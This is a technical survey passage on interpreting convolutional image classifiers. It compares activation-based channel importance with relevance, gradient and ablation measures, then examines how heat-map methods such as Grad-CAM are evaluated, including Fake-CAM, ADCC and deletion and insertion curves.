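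Hohman and colleagues argue that a list of active channels doesn't explain how a network reaches its prediction, so they also measure influence between neighbouring layers. They take one channel's activation map, apply the part of the next layer's filter that corresponds to that channel, and record the maximum of the result. They then combine activations and influences in a graph and use PageRank, an algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages, to select the most important channels.

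The influence measure uses the network's weights, but taking the maximum favours positive influence, so the measure can miss a channel that mainly suppresses another. The graph also ends at the last block of convolutional layers, before the weights that turn pooled activations into class scores, so it can show that one channel drives another but not that either affects the class.

Their main example is the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with. The graph for "tench" contains a channel that responds to hands holding a fish, and Hohman and colleagues conclude that the prediction depends on it. They may well be right, since hands are a useful clue in these photographs, but the activations would be the same if the head gave this channel no weight and recognised the tench by its scales. Checking the channel's readout weight, or removing the channel, would show whether the prediction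 depends on it.

Newer tools still take this approach. In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) display summaries of each channel's activation for different classes, so that users can find channels that respond to only one class. They acknowledge that channels may be redundant or even harmful to the task. An activation summary can't show either, because a channel that counts against a class can be just as active as one that counts for it.

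### Evidence that activity and relevance come apart

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared activations with LRP scores in a trained ResNet in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. For one channel of an intermediate layer, they averaged the activation and the LRP score at each position of the map over many images. Across positions, the correlation between the two averages was only 0.111. At a single position with strong activation, the correlation across images was 0.547. The LRP score there tended to be higher in images with higher activation, but activation accounted for only about 30% of the variation.

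The lower figure compares positions within one channel, not different channels, so it doesn't show that strongly active channels are rarely relevant. It matters more for heat maps, because the common formula assumes that a channel matters most where it is most active. But the figure comes from only one channel, and positive and negative scores can cancel in such a correlation. For example, activations of 1, 1, 4 and 4 with LRP scores of 1, −1, 4 and −4 have a correlation of zero, although the scores largest in magnitude belong to the largest activations.

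Achtibat and colleagues also explain how a high activation can have no relevance. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a₁ − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are activations. If they are 2 and 1, the unit outputs 1 and passes LRP scores back to both inputs. If they are 5 and 6, the unit outputs 0, so neither input gets a score through it, even though both activations are much higher.

This is a real effect, but a score of zero doesn't always mean that the activation made no difference. In the second case, removing a₁ changes nothing because the output is already 0, but removing a₂ raises the output from 0 to 5. So a₂ is suppressing the unit, which a removal test detects and LRP doesn't.

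Their most convincing example involves four channels from a late layer of VGG-16 that all respond to buttons or keys. The channels' activation maps for the same photograph are partly similar. In a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons (7 and 94) mostly received positive LRP scores for the class "remote control". Channel 357, which responds to the layout of a computer keyboard, received negative scores, and channel 446 received none. For a photograph of a laptop and the class "laptop computer", the signs were almost reversed. Channel 357 received positive scores, and the round-button channels received negative ones.

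| Channel | Score for "remote control" | Score for "laptop computer" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 (round buttons) | positive | negative |
| 357 (keyboard layout) | negative | positive |
| 446 (buttons of both kinds) | none | weakly negative or none |

The network seems to use the differences between these channels to tell the two devices apart, although someone who looked only at the activations would probably merge them into one "button" detector. Channel 446 is useful too, since it is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

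The same problem affects attempts to find out what a channel detects. A common method is to collect the images that activate it most, but Achtibat and colleagues collect those in which it has the highest LRP score. In one case, a heat map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark, and the group identified the VGG-16 channels most relevant there. The images that activated these channels most suggested that the channels detect white strokes. The images with the highest LRP scores suggested that the network mainly used the strokes to recognise written characters. The group then looked for other classes in which one of these channels was highly relevant, and found similar watermarks in photographs from several, including "whistle" and "mop". *VITAL* (2025) applies a similar idea to artificial images designed to show what a neuron responds to. It multiplies activations by LRP scores to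 keep out irrelevant background features, although LRP scores already include the activation once.

### Building a classifier from the most active units

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) compared the two criteria directly in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. For a given class, they kept a limited number of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and set the rest to zero. They tested whether this reduced network, which they call an expert, could still recognise the class.

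In one version, they chose units by influence, the gradient of the network's output for the class, averaged over images of the class. They kept the units with the largest positive influence and some with the largest negative influence, trying different numbers of each. In the other, they chose the units with the highest average activation on the same images. The table gives the recall, the share of images of the class that the network recognised, for the best expert of each kind. None of the networks wrongly assigned an image to the class.

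| Class | Original network | Chosen by influence | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Choosing units by influence produced better experts than choosing them by activation for all five classes, and the difference was even larger for small experts. An expert chosen by influence could match the original network with as little as 1% of the layer, while one chosen by activation needed at least half. Experts of around 1% chosen by activation recognised no images of the class in any case Leino and colleagues tried.

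A network with most of a layer switched off can do better than the original because an image counts as a chainsaw only if "chainsaw" scores higher than every other class, and removing units that support other classes makes this easier. Recall therefore partly measures how well a selection removes support for other classes, not only how well it captures what the original network used. This gives influence an advantage, since it takes the class output into account. But it does not easily explain why the small activation experts fail. If the class depended mainly on the most active units, a network that kept them should recognise at least some of the images.

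The experiment covers only five classes and uses units in a fully connected layer, which have no activation maps. It also compares activation alone with the gradient alone. A unit's contribution depends on both, and Leino and colleagues didn't report results for experts chosen by the product of the two.

### Why strong channels often do matter

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the best argument that strongly active channels do matter. Researchers test explanations by replacing the head of a trained network with random weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues argue that strongly active channels will probably still contribute strongly after this change, whatever the random weights are.

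The argument starts with a single unit that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a random weight. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Some inputs are strong and some are weak, and every strong input is at least K times as large as every weak one. Since all the weights come from the same distribution, the larger inputs tend to produce the larger products. If the strong inputs together make a positive contribution, the probability that the weak ones together contribute at least as much is no more than

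1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( K / √(n_weak / n_strong) )

where n_weak and n_strong are the numbers of inputs of each kind. For one strong input and one weak one, with K = 4, the probability is about 8%. With K = 10 it is about 3%. Large numbers of weak inputs can partly make up for their size. If 100 of them compete with four strong ones and K is 4, the probability is about 29%.

The second step relates contributions to explanation scores. Suppose two inputs are connected only to this unit, both contribute positively, and one contributes at least as much as the other. Binder and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Shapley values and a common variant of LRP all give the larger contributor a score at least as large in absolute value. They conclude that regions with strongly active channels will probably dominate the explanation, whether the head is trained or random.

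In the paper's supplement, Binder and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. They compare the strongest 5–15% of the activations in a layer with the weakest 10–50%. In the deeper layers of ResNet-50 that they plot, the weak activations had at most about a 5% chance of overtaking the strong ones. In the first layers of EfficientNet-B0, the chance reached about 30%. The result is partly due to the many weak activations that are exactly zero, which contribute nothing under any weights. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of all activations are zero or less.

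They also kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16, randomised the rest with five different seeds, and compared LRP maps before and after. The maps still marked features such as a face, the outline of a fish and a flagstick with positive or negative scores, while the surface of a lake and the grass remained mostly unmarked. These few examples fit what their theorem predicts, though Binder and colleagues point out that it covers only a single unit.

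### What the argument supports

In the four-channel example, channel 4 is four times as active as channel 1. If we knew only that the head's weights were random, there would be an 84% probability that channel 4 makes the larger contribution, ignoring sign. In the actual head, channel 4 has a weight of 0 and channel 1 has a weight of 2, so channel 4 contributes nothing and channel 1 contributes 2. The theorem gives a good guess when the weights are unknown, but anyone computing an explanation has the head and can calculate each channel's contribution.

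The argument also doesn't establish the sign of a channel's contribution. A normal distribution with mean zero produces as many negative weights as positive ones, so a strongly active channel is as likely to count against the class as for it. With a random head, a heat map that treats strong activation as evidence for the class would be wrong about half the time. This also removes much of the apparent conflict with Achtibat and colleagues, because strong activations can dominate an explanation in absolute terms while their correlation with the signed LRP scores is close to zero.

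For any linear head, a channel's activation still limits its contribution measured from zero. If no readout weight in the example is larger than 2 in absolute value, the four channels can contribute at most 2, 6, 1 and 8. They actually contribute 2, 1.5, −0.5 and 0. Channel 1 reaches its limit, while channel 4 has the highest limit and is the furthest below it. A low activation can therefore rule out a large contribution, but a high activation can't establish that the channel matters. Low activation rules out a large contribution only when zero is the reference value, since a channel with zero activation can contribute when we measure from its average.

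The theorem also assumes that the weights are independent of the activations, and training can easily violate this. If one channel's values are ten times as large as another's, the head can use weights a tenth as large to get the same effect. A channel that responds strongly to every photograph also does little to separate the classes, so its weights need not differ much between classes. In both cases, the strongest channels would matter less to the choice of class than they would with random weights.

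### Multiplying activation by the gradient

Research on pruning, which removes channels to make networks faster, has tested on a larger scale whether activation predicts the effect of removing a channel. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) fine-tuned a VGG-16 to recognise 200 species of birds. They then removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn and ranked the channels by the change in training loss. They judged quicker criteria against this ranking.

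One of these criteria was the mean activation, on the assumption that a feature detector with small outputs isn't important for the task. Another was the absolute value of the mean, over all positions of the map, of the activation times the gradient of the loss. Of the criteria compared, this second one agreed best with the removal ranking, and it also gave better results than activation for pruning networks. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) later found a very high correlation between similar criteria and the effect of removal in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

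The product matches XGrad-CAM's total for a channel in the heat map, except that it uses the loss instead of the class score. In the four-channel example, with the gradient of the score, the product is proportional to the contributions 2, 1.5, −0.5 and 0, so it ranks channel 4 last. Computing it takes one more backward pass than computing the activation alone. But a pruning criterion averages over a whole dataset and ignores the direction of the effect, so it can't show which class a channel supports. A channel that matters only for pelicans would rank low in a dataset with few pelicans, even if the network couldn't recognise any pelicans without it.

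## Association with the class, use by the network and replaceability

"Important channel" can mean that the channel's activity is associated with the class in the data, that the network relies on the channel, or that no other channel could take its place. A channel can have one of these properties without the others. In a network that recognises cows by their heads, the grass detector is associated with cows, but the network doesn't use it. Another network may use two duplicate fur detectors even though either could replace the other. A network can also depend heavily on a channel whose activity is unrelated to the class.

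### A channel that only cancels noise

Suppose channel A responds to fur and light, while channel B responds only to light. Fur adds 2 to A. Light adds 1 to each channel in a dim photograph and 5 in a bright one. The head computes the score for "dog" as A − B.

| Photograph | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dim | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog, bright | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| No dog, dim | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No dog, bright | 5 | 5 | 0 |

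B averages 3 whether or not there is a dog, so it isn't associated with the class. But the network still needs B, because A alone is higher for the bright photograph without a dog (5) than for the dim photograph with one (3).

Statisticians call B a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the class by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another variable. Its weight is as large in magnitude as A's, so a large weight doesn't show that a channel is associated with the class. B's negative weight doesn't mean bright light lowers the dog score, because light raises A by the same amount.

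In a heat map, B has to cancel the light at each position. Suppose the dog is on the left and a bright window is on the right, so that A's map is (2, 5) and B's is (0, 5). With the readout weights 1 and −1, class activation mapping gives (2, 0), which marks only the dog. Grad-CAM++ drops channels with negative gradients, so it would use A alone and mark the window more brightly than the dog. Ablation-CAM, which counts the activation twice, would weight the channels in the ratio 3.5 to −2.5 and produce a map proportional to (7, 5), in which the window is almost as bright as the dog.

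### From weights to patterns

The example adapts one from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). There, the channels are measurements of the brain, such as electrode signals. One channel records a brain signal mixed with a distractor such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the distractor. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

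In another of their examples, the first channel carries the signal and the second carries none, but the best linear classifier gives the second twice the weight of the first. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the classifier's output. The second channel helps because its noise is negatively correlated with the noise in the first. Adding twice the second channel to the first lowers the variance of the noise from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the signal unchanged.

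Haufe and colleagues therefore convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern. They write each channel x_k as a multiple of the classifier's output s plus a remainder:

x_k = a_k · s + e_k

If the remainder e_k is uncorrelated with s, only one value of a_k is possible:

a_k = Cov(x_k, s) / Var(s)

The pattern therefore shows how strongly each channel rises and falls with the output. It is 1 for A and 0 for B in the dog example, and proportional to 1 and 0 in the example with weights of 1 and 2. When the channels are uncorrelated, a_k is proportional to the channel's weight times its variance. When they are correlated, patterns and weights can differ greatly in size and in sign.

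The same calculation works for a linear head, with the pooled activations as x and the class score as s. But the pattern wouldn't show which channels the network uses. The unused grass detector would get a high value because grass usually accompanies cows, and B would get zero even though removing it ruins the predictions.

Haufe and colleagues used classifiers only as a tool for learning about the brain. Someone explaining a classifier wants to know how it computes its score, and the weights are the right starting point for that. Haufe and colleagues' argument is therefore an objection to inferring from a channel's weight that the channel's pattern is associated with the class in the world, not to using class activation mapping to explain a network.

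### Benchmarks with suppressor variables

Later work turned this argument into tests for explanation methods. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the class. Its benchmark defines importance by the statistical relation, so data can be generated in which the important features are known in advance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a problem with two features much like A and B, and counts a feature as important only if it is associated with the class.

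Many methods fail this standard. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that various popular methods systematically assign importance to suppressors. It warns that a high score for a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or age, doesn't necessarily mean the model "uses" the attribute to make its prediction. The model may only be subtracting the attribute's effect from other features.

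The warning is useful for anyone who would take such a score as proof of discrimination. However, a network that subtracts a feature is still using it. Raising B from 5 to 6 without changing A would lower the score for "dog" by 1, so a method that gave B no importance would be wrong about the network. A method that fails these benchmarks doesn't measure association, but it may still correctly describe what the network computes.

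*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that testing features for association one at a time also misses features that matter only jointly. Suppose a class occurs exactly when one of two channels is active and the other isn't. If all four combinations are equally common, neither channel alone is associated with the class, but together they determine it.

Some explanations may not closely track either association or use. *Feature salience* (2026) trained image classifiers on three versions of a two-class task, in which the photographs had no watermarks, watermarks that depended on the class, or watermarks that appeared regardless of the class. The explanation methods behaved much like simple edge detectors, which do not use the classifier at all. The methods also gave the watermarks much less importance when low numbers, rather than high ones, represented bright pixels. The paper concludes that the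 visual prominence of a structure influences these explanations more than the network's learned associations do.

### BroadCAM: weights fitted to the labels

*BroadCAM* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2023) replaces the classifier's weights with new ones fitted to the class labels, because the original weights and the heat maps made with them become unreliable when there are few training images. The heat maps are meant to serve as rough outlines of objects, from which another network can learn to segment images without hand-drawn masks.

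BroadCAM trains a classifier in the usual way, then keeps only its convolutional layers. It pools the activation maps of the last two layers for every training image and predicts the labels from these pooled activations with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights. It also computes extra features from the pooled activations, but these are linear, so it can fold them back into a single weight per channel and class. It uses these weights in the common formula, including the ReLU.

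The table compares BroadCAM with ordinary class activation mapping for classifiers trained on 1% or all of the training images. VOC2012 and OpenImages30k contain everyday photographs, and BCSS-WSSS contains images of breast cancer tissue. The scores measure how well the maps match hand-drawn masks, and higher is better. Each dataset has its own measure, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

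| Dataset | CAM, 1% | BroadCAM, 1% | CAM, 100% | BroadCAM, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2012 (ResNeSt269) | 29.95 | 49.87 | 58.45 | 57.49 |
| BCSS-WSSS | 55.91 | 66.63 | 74.14 | 74.93 |
| OpenImages30k | 38.47 | 52.71 | 65.05 | 68.10 |

One percent of the VOC2012 training set is about 106 photographs for 20 classes. BroadCAM has a large advantage with this little data, but the advantage disappears with the full training set. The additional layer doesn't explain the gain. With a ResNeSt101 trained on 1% of VOC2012, BroadCAM scored 46.2 with the last layer alone and 46.4 with both, while ordinary class activation mapping scored 33.9.

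Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to weights that better match each channel's "class relevance", which they define as the overlap between the area where the channel is active and the hand-drawn mask of the object. In two examples from the 1% networks, several channels that covered the object well had negative weights in the network's own final layer but positive weights in BroadCAM.

For segmentation, BroadCAM's weights are clearly preferable in these examples. But if a network gives a negative weight for "dog" to a channel that is active on the dog, that activity lowers the network's score for "dog", and a faithful map should show this. BroadCAM hides the fault by replacing the network's weights with better ones, so its map explains a different classifier, made up of the network's convolutional layers and the ridge regression. The map could mislead someone checking why the original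 network misclassified a photograph.

BroadCAM's weights don't measure association either, since regression also uses suppressors. If we fit a regression with a negligible penalty to the four photographs in the dog example, coding "dog" as 1 and "no dog" as 0, A gets a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of −0.5.

### Removing single channels

Researchers began comparing association with the effect of removal well before this. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* measured association by class selectivity. For each channel, one finds the class with the highest average activation, and compares that average, μ_max, with the average over all other classes, μ_other:

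selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

A channel active for only one class scores 1, and one equally active for all classes scores 0. In the dog example, A scores (5 − 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.25 and B scores 0.

Removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing others. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity and damage even had a rank correlation of −0.428. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. A small network without convolutions, trained on handwritten digits, had a correlation of only 0.095. The paper concludes that selective channels may be unnecessary or even harmful, and that studying them to understand a network may be misleading.

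However, the experiment measured damage over all classes together. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured it for each class separately, using an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of place. One channel in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

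Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, but found that it predicts the largest drop in any single class fairly well. The two results are compatible, because a class that makes up 1/365 of the test images hardly affects the average. It is less clear how strongly selectivity and the largest drop are related. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) gives a correlation between the two of only about 0.22 in magnitude, and notes that many highly selective units were unimportant.

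Groups of channels can matter even more to a class. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) ranked the 512 channels of one layer by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts in the training images, then tested the ranking on other images. Removing the top four lowered accuracy at identifying whether a scene was a ski resort from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

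These removals show that the network uses the channels. Removals that do no damage are harder to interpret, because other channels may carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that the results could conflict because studies relied on removing single units. It also points out that removal can only show what a trained network does with selective units, not whether it needed to learn them.

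### Measuring replaceability

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measure a channel's relation to the task separately from its overlap with other channels. They trained a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 and a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with five random seeds each. They then computed three main quantities for each channel from 5,000 training images:

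- *Input capture* is ½ · log(1 + v/m), where v is the variance of the channel's output and m is the median variance in its layer. A channel with a higher score passes on more of the variation in its input.
- *Peer overlap* is the average of −½ · log(1 − ρ²) over all other channels in the layer, where ρ is the correlation between the two channels' activations. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83.
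- *Task information* uses the same formula, but ρ is now the correlation between the channel's pooled activation and the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

In their terms, a channel with high input capture and low peer overlap is hard to replace.

In the trained networks, input capture and task information were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation within a layer averaged 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across layers and seeds. In separate runs that followed the networks through training, the correlation began at 0.71 in ResNet-18 and 0.72 in VGG-16. It fell to 0.39 and 0.05 after ten epochs (passes through the training data) and ended at 0.22 and 0.02. Training thus weakened the relationship between the two properties, although more of it remained in ResNet-18 than the pooled average suggests.

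Safaai and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simplified linear model. The change to a filter that most increases its input capture generally points in a different direction from the change that most increases its task information. In ResNet-18, the two directions stayed nearly perpendicular throughout training, so training could raise one quantity without raising the other.

They then removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and measured the increase in the loss. They also tried replacing a channel's activations with predictions from a linear regression on eight other channels in the layer. Among channels whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.001, replacement gave a lower loss than removal in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the increase. Replacement worked better for channels that the regression could predict accurately. Among channels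 with similar task information, the share of the increase undone had a rank correlation of 0.218 with the accuracy of the prediction and 0.006 with input capture.

The correlation of 0.218 is partly built in, since replacing a channel with a near copy of itself can't do much harm. The 68.7% is more informative because it measures how much of what the network used was also present in other channels. The experimenters recovered this information by fitting a regression and inserting its output; the network didn't recover it by itself. Removing a channel can therefore still cause damage even if the channel is replaceable in this sense. Input capture and peer overlap together explained less than 4% of the variation in that damage.

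### Pruning and its exceptions

In the pruning tests, Safaai and colleagues removed between 10% and 95% of the channels, briefly retrained the network, and measured how much accuracy remained for a given reduction in computation. The best score based on input capture and peer overlap did better than the best score based on task information by 8.0 points in ResNet-18, 6.6 in VGG-16 and 10.1 in MobileNetV2. It also did better in all 11 other combinations of dataset and network they tried.

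In ResNet-18, the winning method also used gradients to decide how many channels to remove from each layer, so its lead doesn't come from these two quantities alone. A simpler score without gradients or task information led by only about 2 points (0.713 against 0.694).

A further comparison, over a slightly narrower range of savings, included random removal:

| Basis for choosing channels | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
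|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from input capture and peer overlap | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Best score from task information | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Size of the filter's weights | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |

Pruning channels at random worked better than pruning by the best task-information score in both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. In VGG-16, random pruning also beat the best score from input capture and peer overlap, and pruning by the size of the weights worked better still. Safaai and colleagues acknowledge that VGG-16 is an exception and don't claim to have found a generally superior pruning method. Their results give good reason not to prune by task information, but weaker reason to prefer their own measures in every network.

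The estimates of task information are also fragile. The formula captures only linear relationships. When the group used a more flexible estimator, the new ranking of channels had an average correlation with the original of between 0.02 and 0.10, depending on the network. The choice of target matters just as much. Using the class labels instead of the margin gave an almost unrelated ranking, although its correlation with input capture was still low, at 0.095. The margin is also a poor measure of association with a particular class, because it reflects how clearly the network recognises images of all 100 classes.

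Input capture again has the problem of arbitrary scale, because the group measured it before batch normalisation, which brings each channel to a standard spread. The group rescaled the filters in a way that left the predictions practically the same, but the ranking by output variance, on which input capture depends, changed greatly. Some of the separation during training may therefore reflect arbitrary changes of scale rather than changes in what the channels do. Peer overlap and task information don't have this problem because they depend only on correlations.

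Whether other channels could replace a channel after retraining does not matter for explaining a single prediction. If the score for a photograph depended on a fur detector, a faithful explanation has to include that detector, even if the network could have been trained to work without it. Replaceability matters to someone who wants to shrink the network or to conclude from a harmless removal that the channel carried nothing useful.

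### Shared content in trained networks

In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) reports that channels with positive and negative weights cancel what they share in trained networks, much as in the dog example. Shu turns each channel into a picture by sending its activation map backwards through the network to the pixels, with small trained corrections between stages, and then adds up the pictures using a class's readout weights. In four convolutional networks, the positively weighted channels and the negatively weighted channels each produced a picture of both the animal and its background. Adding the two pictures cancelled most of the background and made the animal stand out.

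The corrections may have contributed to this result, since Shu trained them to make the channels' pictures together reproduce the photograph, which could favour pictures that show the whole scene. In a vision transformer, the sum didn't concentrate on the animal in this way.

Shu also tested whether these pictures predict the effect of removing channels. For a photograph of a Birman cat, Shu ranked the channels by how much of each picture's energy (the sum of its squared values) fell on the tail, and then removed channels in this order for all test images of Birmans. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 if the tail channels were removed first, 0.88 if they were removed last, and 0.83 if the order was random. The ranking from one photograph therefore carried over to the whole breed, which suggests that the network uses these channels to recognise Birmans.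 But the test covers only the tail and only one breed, and without a comparison with other parts of the cat, it can't show that the tail in particular matters.

The probability of 0.83 after random removal also suggests that many channels were replaceable. Shu found more evidence of this in ConvNeXt-Base, a recent convolutional network, by keeping some of its final channels and training a new linear classifier on them. With 10% of the channels, chosen to be both active and different from one another, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%. With 2%, this selection method still reached 82.2%, while choosing the most active channels gave 80.2%, slightly less than the 80.7% from choosing at random. Shu's explanation is that strongly active channels can be highly redundant, so keeping them all may preserve the same information several times.

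## What tests of heat maps show about channel weights

Researchers usually test the finished heat map and rarely check individual channel weights. They compare the map with a drawn outline of the object, or mask parts of the image and run the network again. These tests can expose a bad map, but passing them doesn't establish that the weights are right, because many different sets of weights produce the same map.

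The last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. Before the ReLU, the common formula therefore gives only 49 equations for 2,048 weights, so the weights can change in at least 1,999 independent ways without changing the map. The fifth channel we added to the four-channel example shows this on a small scale. It adds −8 at the top left, where channel 1 adds 8, so setting both weights to zero leaves the heat map unchanged. Yet removing either channel changes the class score by 2.

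### Comparing the map with a drawn outline

Localisation tests compare the map with a box or outline a person drew around the object. The pointing game counts how often the map's brightest point falls inside it. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area shared by the bright part of the map and the outlined region by the total area the two cover. Lift, as before, measures how strongly the brightness concentrates inside the outline.

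A heat map can pass a localization test even when its weights hardly depend on the classifier. On the 859 brain scans in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, LayerCAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 30.7% of cases, compared with 25.4% for HiResCAM and 19.9% for Grad-CAM. But LayerCAM's maps were also the ones that barely changed when random numbers replaced the classifier's weights.

A map can also fail for reasons unrelated to its weights. Grad-CAM's brightest point lay inside 46.9% of the meningiomas but only 1.3% of the pituitary tumours, which on average cover less than one cell of the 8 × 8 grid. Bilinear enlargement puts the map's peak at the centre of a cell, and a small tumour may lie between the centres. *SVD-Fusion CAM* estimates that a target must cover about 2 × 2 cells to avoid this problem.

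Grid size doesn't fully explain the scores, though. Gliomas and meningiomas cover similar numbers of cells (2.5 and 3.0), but HiResCAM's median lift was 1.35 for gliomas and 3.74 for meningiomas. The paper suggests that the classifier may use the swelling around a glioma, which lies outside the drawn outline. If so, a faithful map would score badly. Nobody tested this by removing the swelling from the scans.

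The localisation measures rank the methods in opposite orders. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, the IoU was 42.8% for Grad-CAM++, 37.8% for Grad-CAM and 34.8% for HiResCAM, while the lift was 1.40, 1.53 and 1.63 respectively. The objects fill 44% of the image on average, so a broad map overlaps more of the box even if much of its brightness lies outside.

### Average drop, and a map that explains nothing

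To compute the average drop, one multiplies each photograph by its normalised heat map and runs the network on the result. If the class probability is P for the original and P_map for the masked photograph, the drop in percent is

100 · max(0, P − P_map) / P

Suppose two photographs each have a probability of 0.5, and masking changes it to 0.4 for one and 0.9 for the other. The drops are 20% and 0%, because a rise counts as no drop, so the average drop is 10%. The average increase is the share of photographs whose probability rises, which is 50% here.

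Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed that a useless map can easily score well on average drop, which measures how much the network's confidence in a class falls when the image is multiplied by the map (lower is better). Their Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top left corner, whatever the image, class or network, so multiplying an image by it changes almost nothing. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the average drop for ResNet-50 was 0.4% with Fake-CAM, 8.6% with Score-CAM and 33.0% with Grad-CAM.

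Fake-CAM's average increase was 47.5%, also the highest for that network. A tiny change to a photograph raises the probability about as often as it lowers it, so a map that barely changes the photograph should score close to 50%. In Poppi and colleagues' figures, Fake-CAM beat the real methods on average drop for all six networks, but Score-CAM had a higher average increase on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. They nevertheless state that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both measures for every network.

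Ordinary channel weights can produce such a map too. In the four-channel example, channel 2 is equally active everywhere. If we give it a weight of 1 and every other channel a weight of 0, the heat map holds 3 at all four positions. After normalisation, the map leaves the photograph unchanged, so the average drop is zero. The map also averages to the class score of 3, even though channel 1, the largest contributor, has a weight of 0.

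### A combined measure: ADCC

Poppi and colleagues respond with a measure that combines three quantities, each as a fraction between 0 and 1:

- *Coherency* is the correlation between the heat map and a second heat map, computed after masking the photograph with the first. They rescale it so that 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement.
- *Complexity* is the average brightness of the normalised map.
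- *Average drop* is the measure described above.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity, and one minus average drop:

ADCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) ]

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any of its parts is close to zero. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its complexity is practically 1, so its ADCC is 0.01%. The measure also narrows the gap between real methods. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ had a much lower average drop than Grad-CAM (12.8% against 33.0%), but its maps were twice as bright (44.0% against 22.2%), and the two had nearly the same ADCC (75.9% and 75.3%).

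ADCC rules out the flat map, but other methods that ignore the input could still score well. A method that always returns the same bright disc in the middle of the picture would have perfect coherency because it ignores the input. If its complexity were 30% and its average drop 40%, which is conceivable for photographs with a central subject, its ADCC would be 73.3%, higher than the 70.0% Grad-CAM scored on ResNet-18. The complexity term also penalises a faithful map if the network uses the whole scene.

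### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion and insertion tests track the class probability while removing or adding pixels in order of their brightness on the map. A good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

Only the order of the pixels matters in these tests. Squaring every value of a normalised map turns 0.5 into 0.25 and darkens the masked photograph, which changes the average drop but leaves both curves the same. Bright maps don't directly score better. A flat map has no order, however, so the software has to break the ties. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had a better insertion score than Grad-CAM (35.7% against 19.6%) but a far worse deletion score (32.9% against 11.1%).

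A random order of pixels is a useful baseline. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) included one when they tested a small network that recognises 38 hand signs. They used 200 test images and a blurred background for deletion and insertion.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
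| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% | 7.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% | 0.5% |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – | – |

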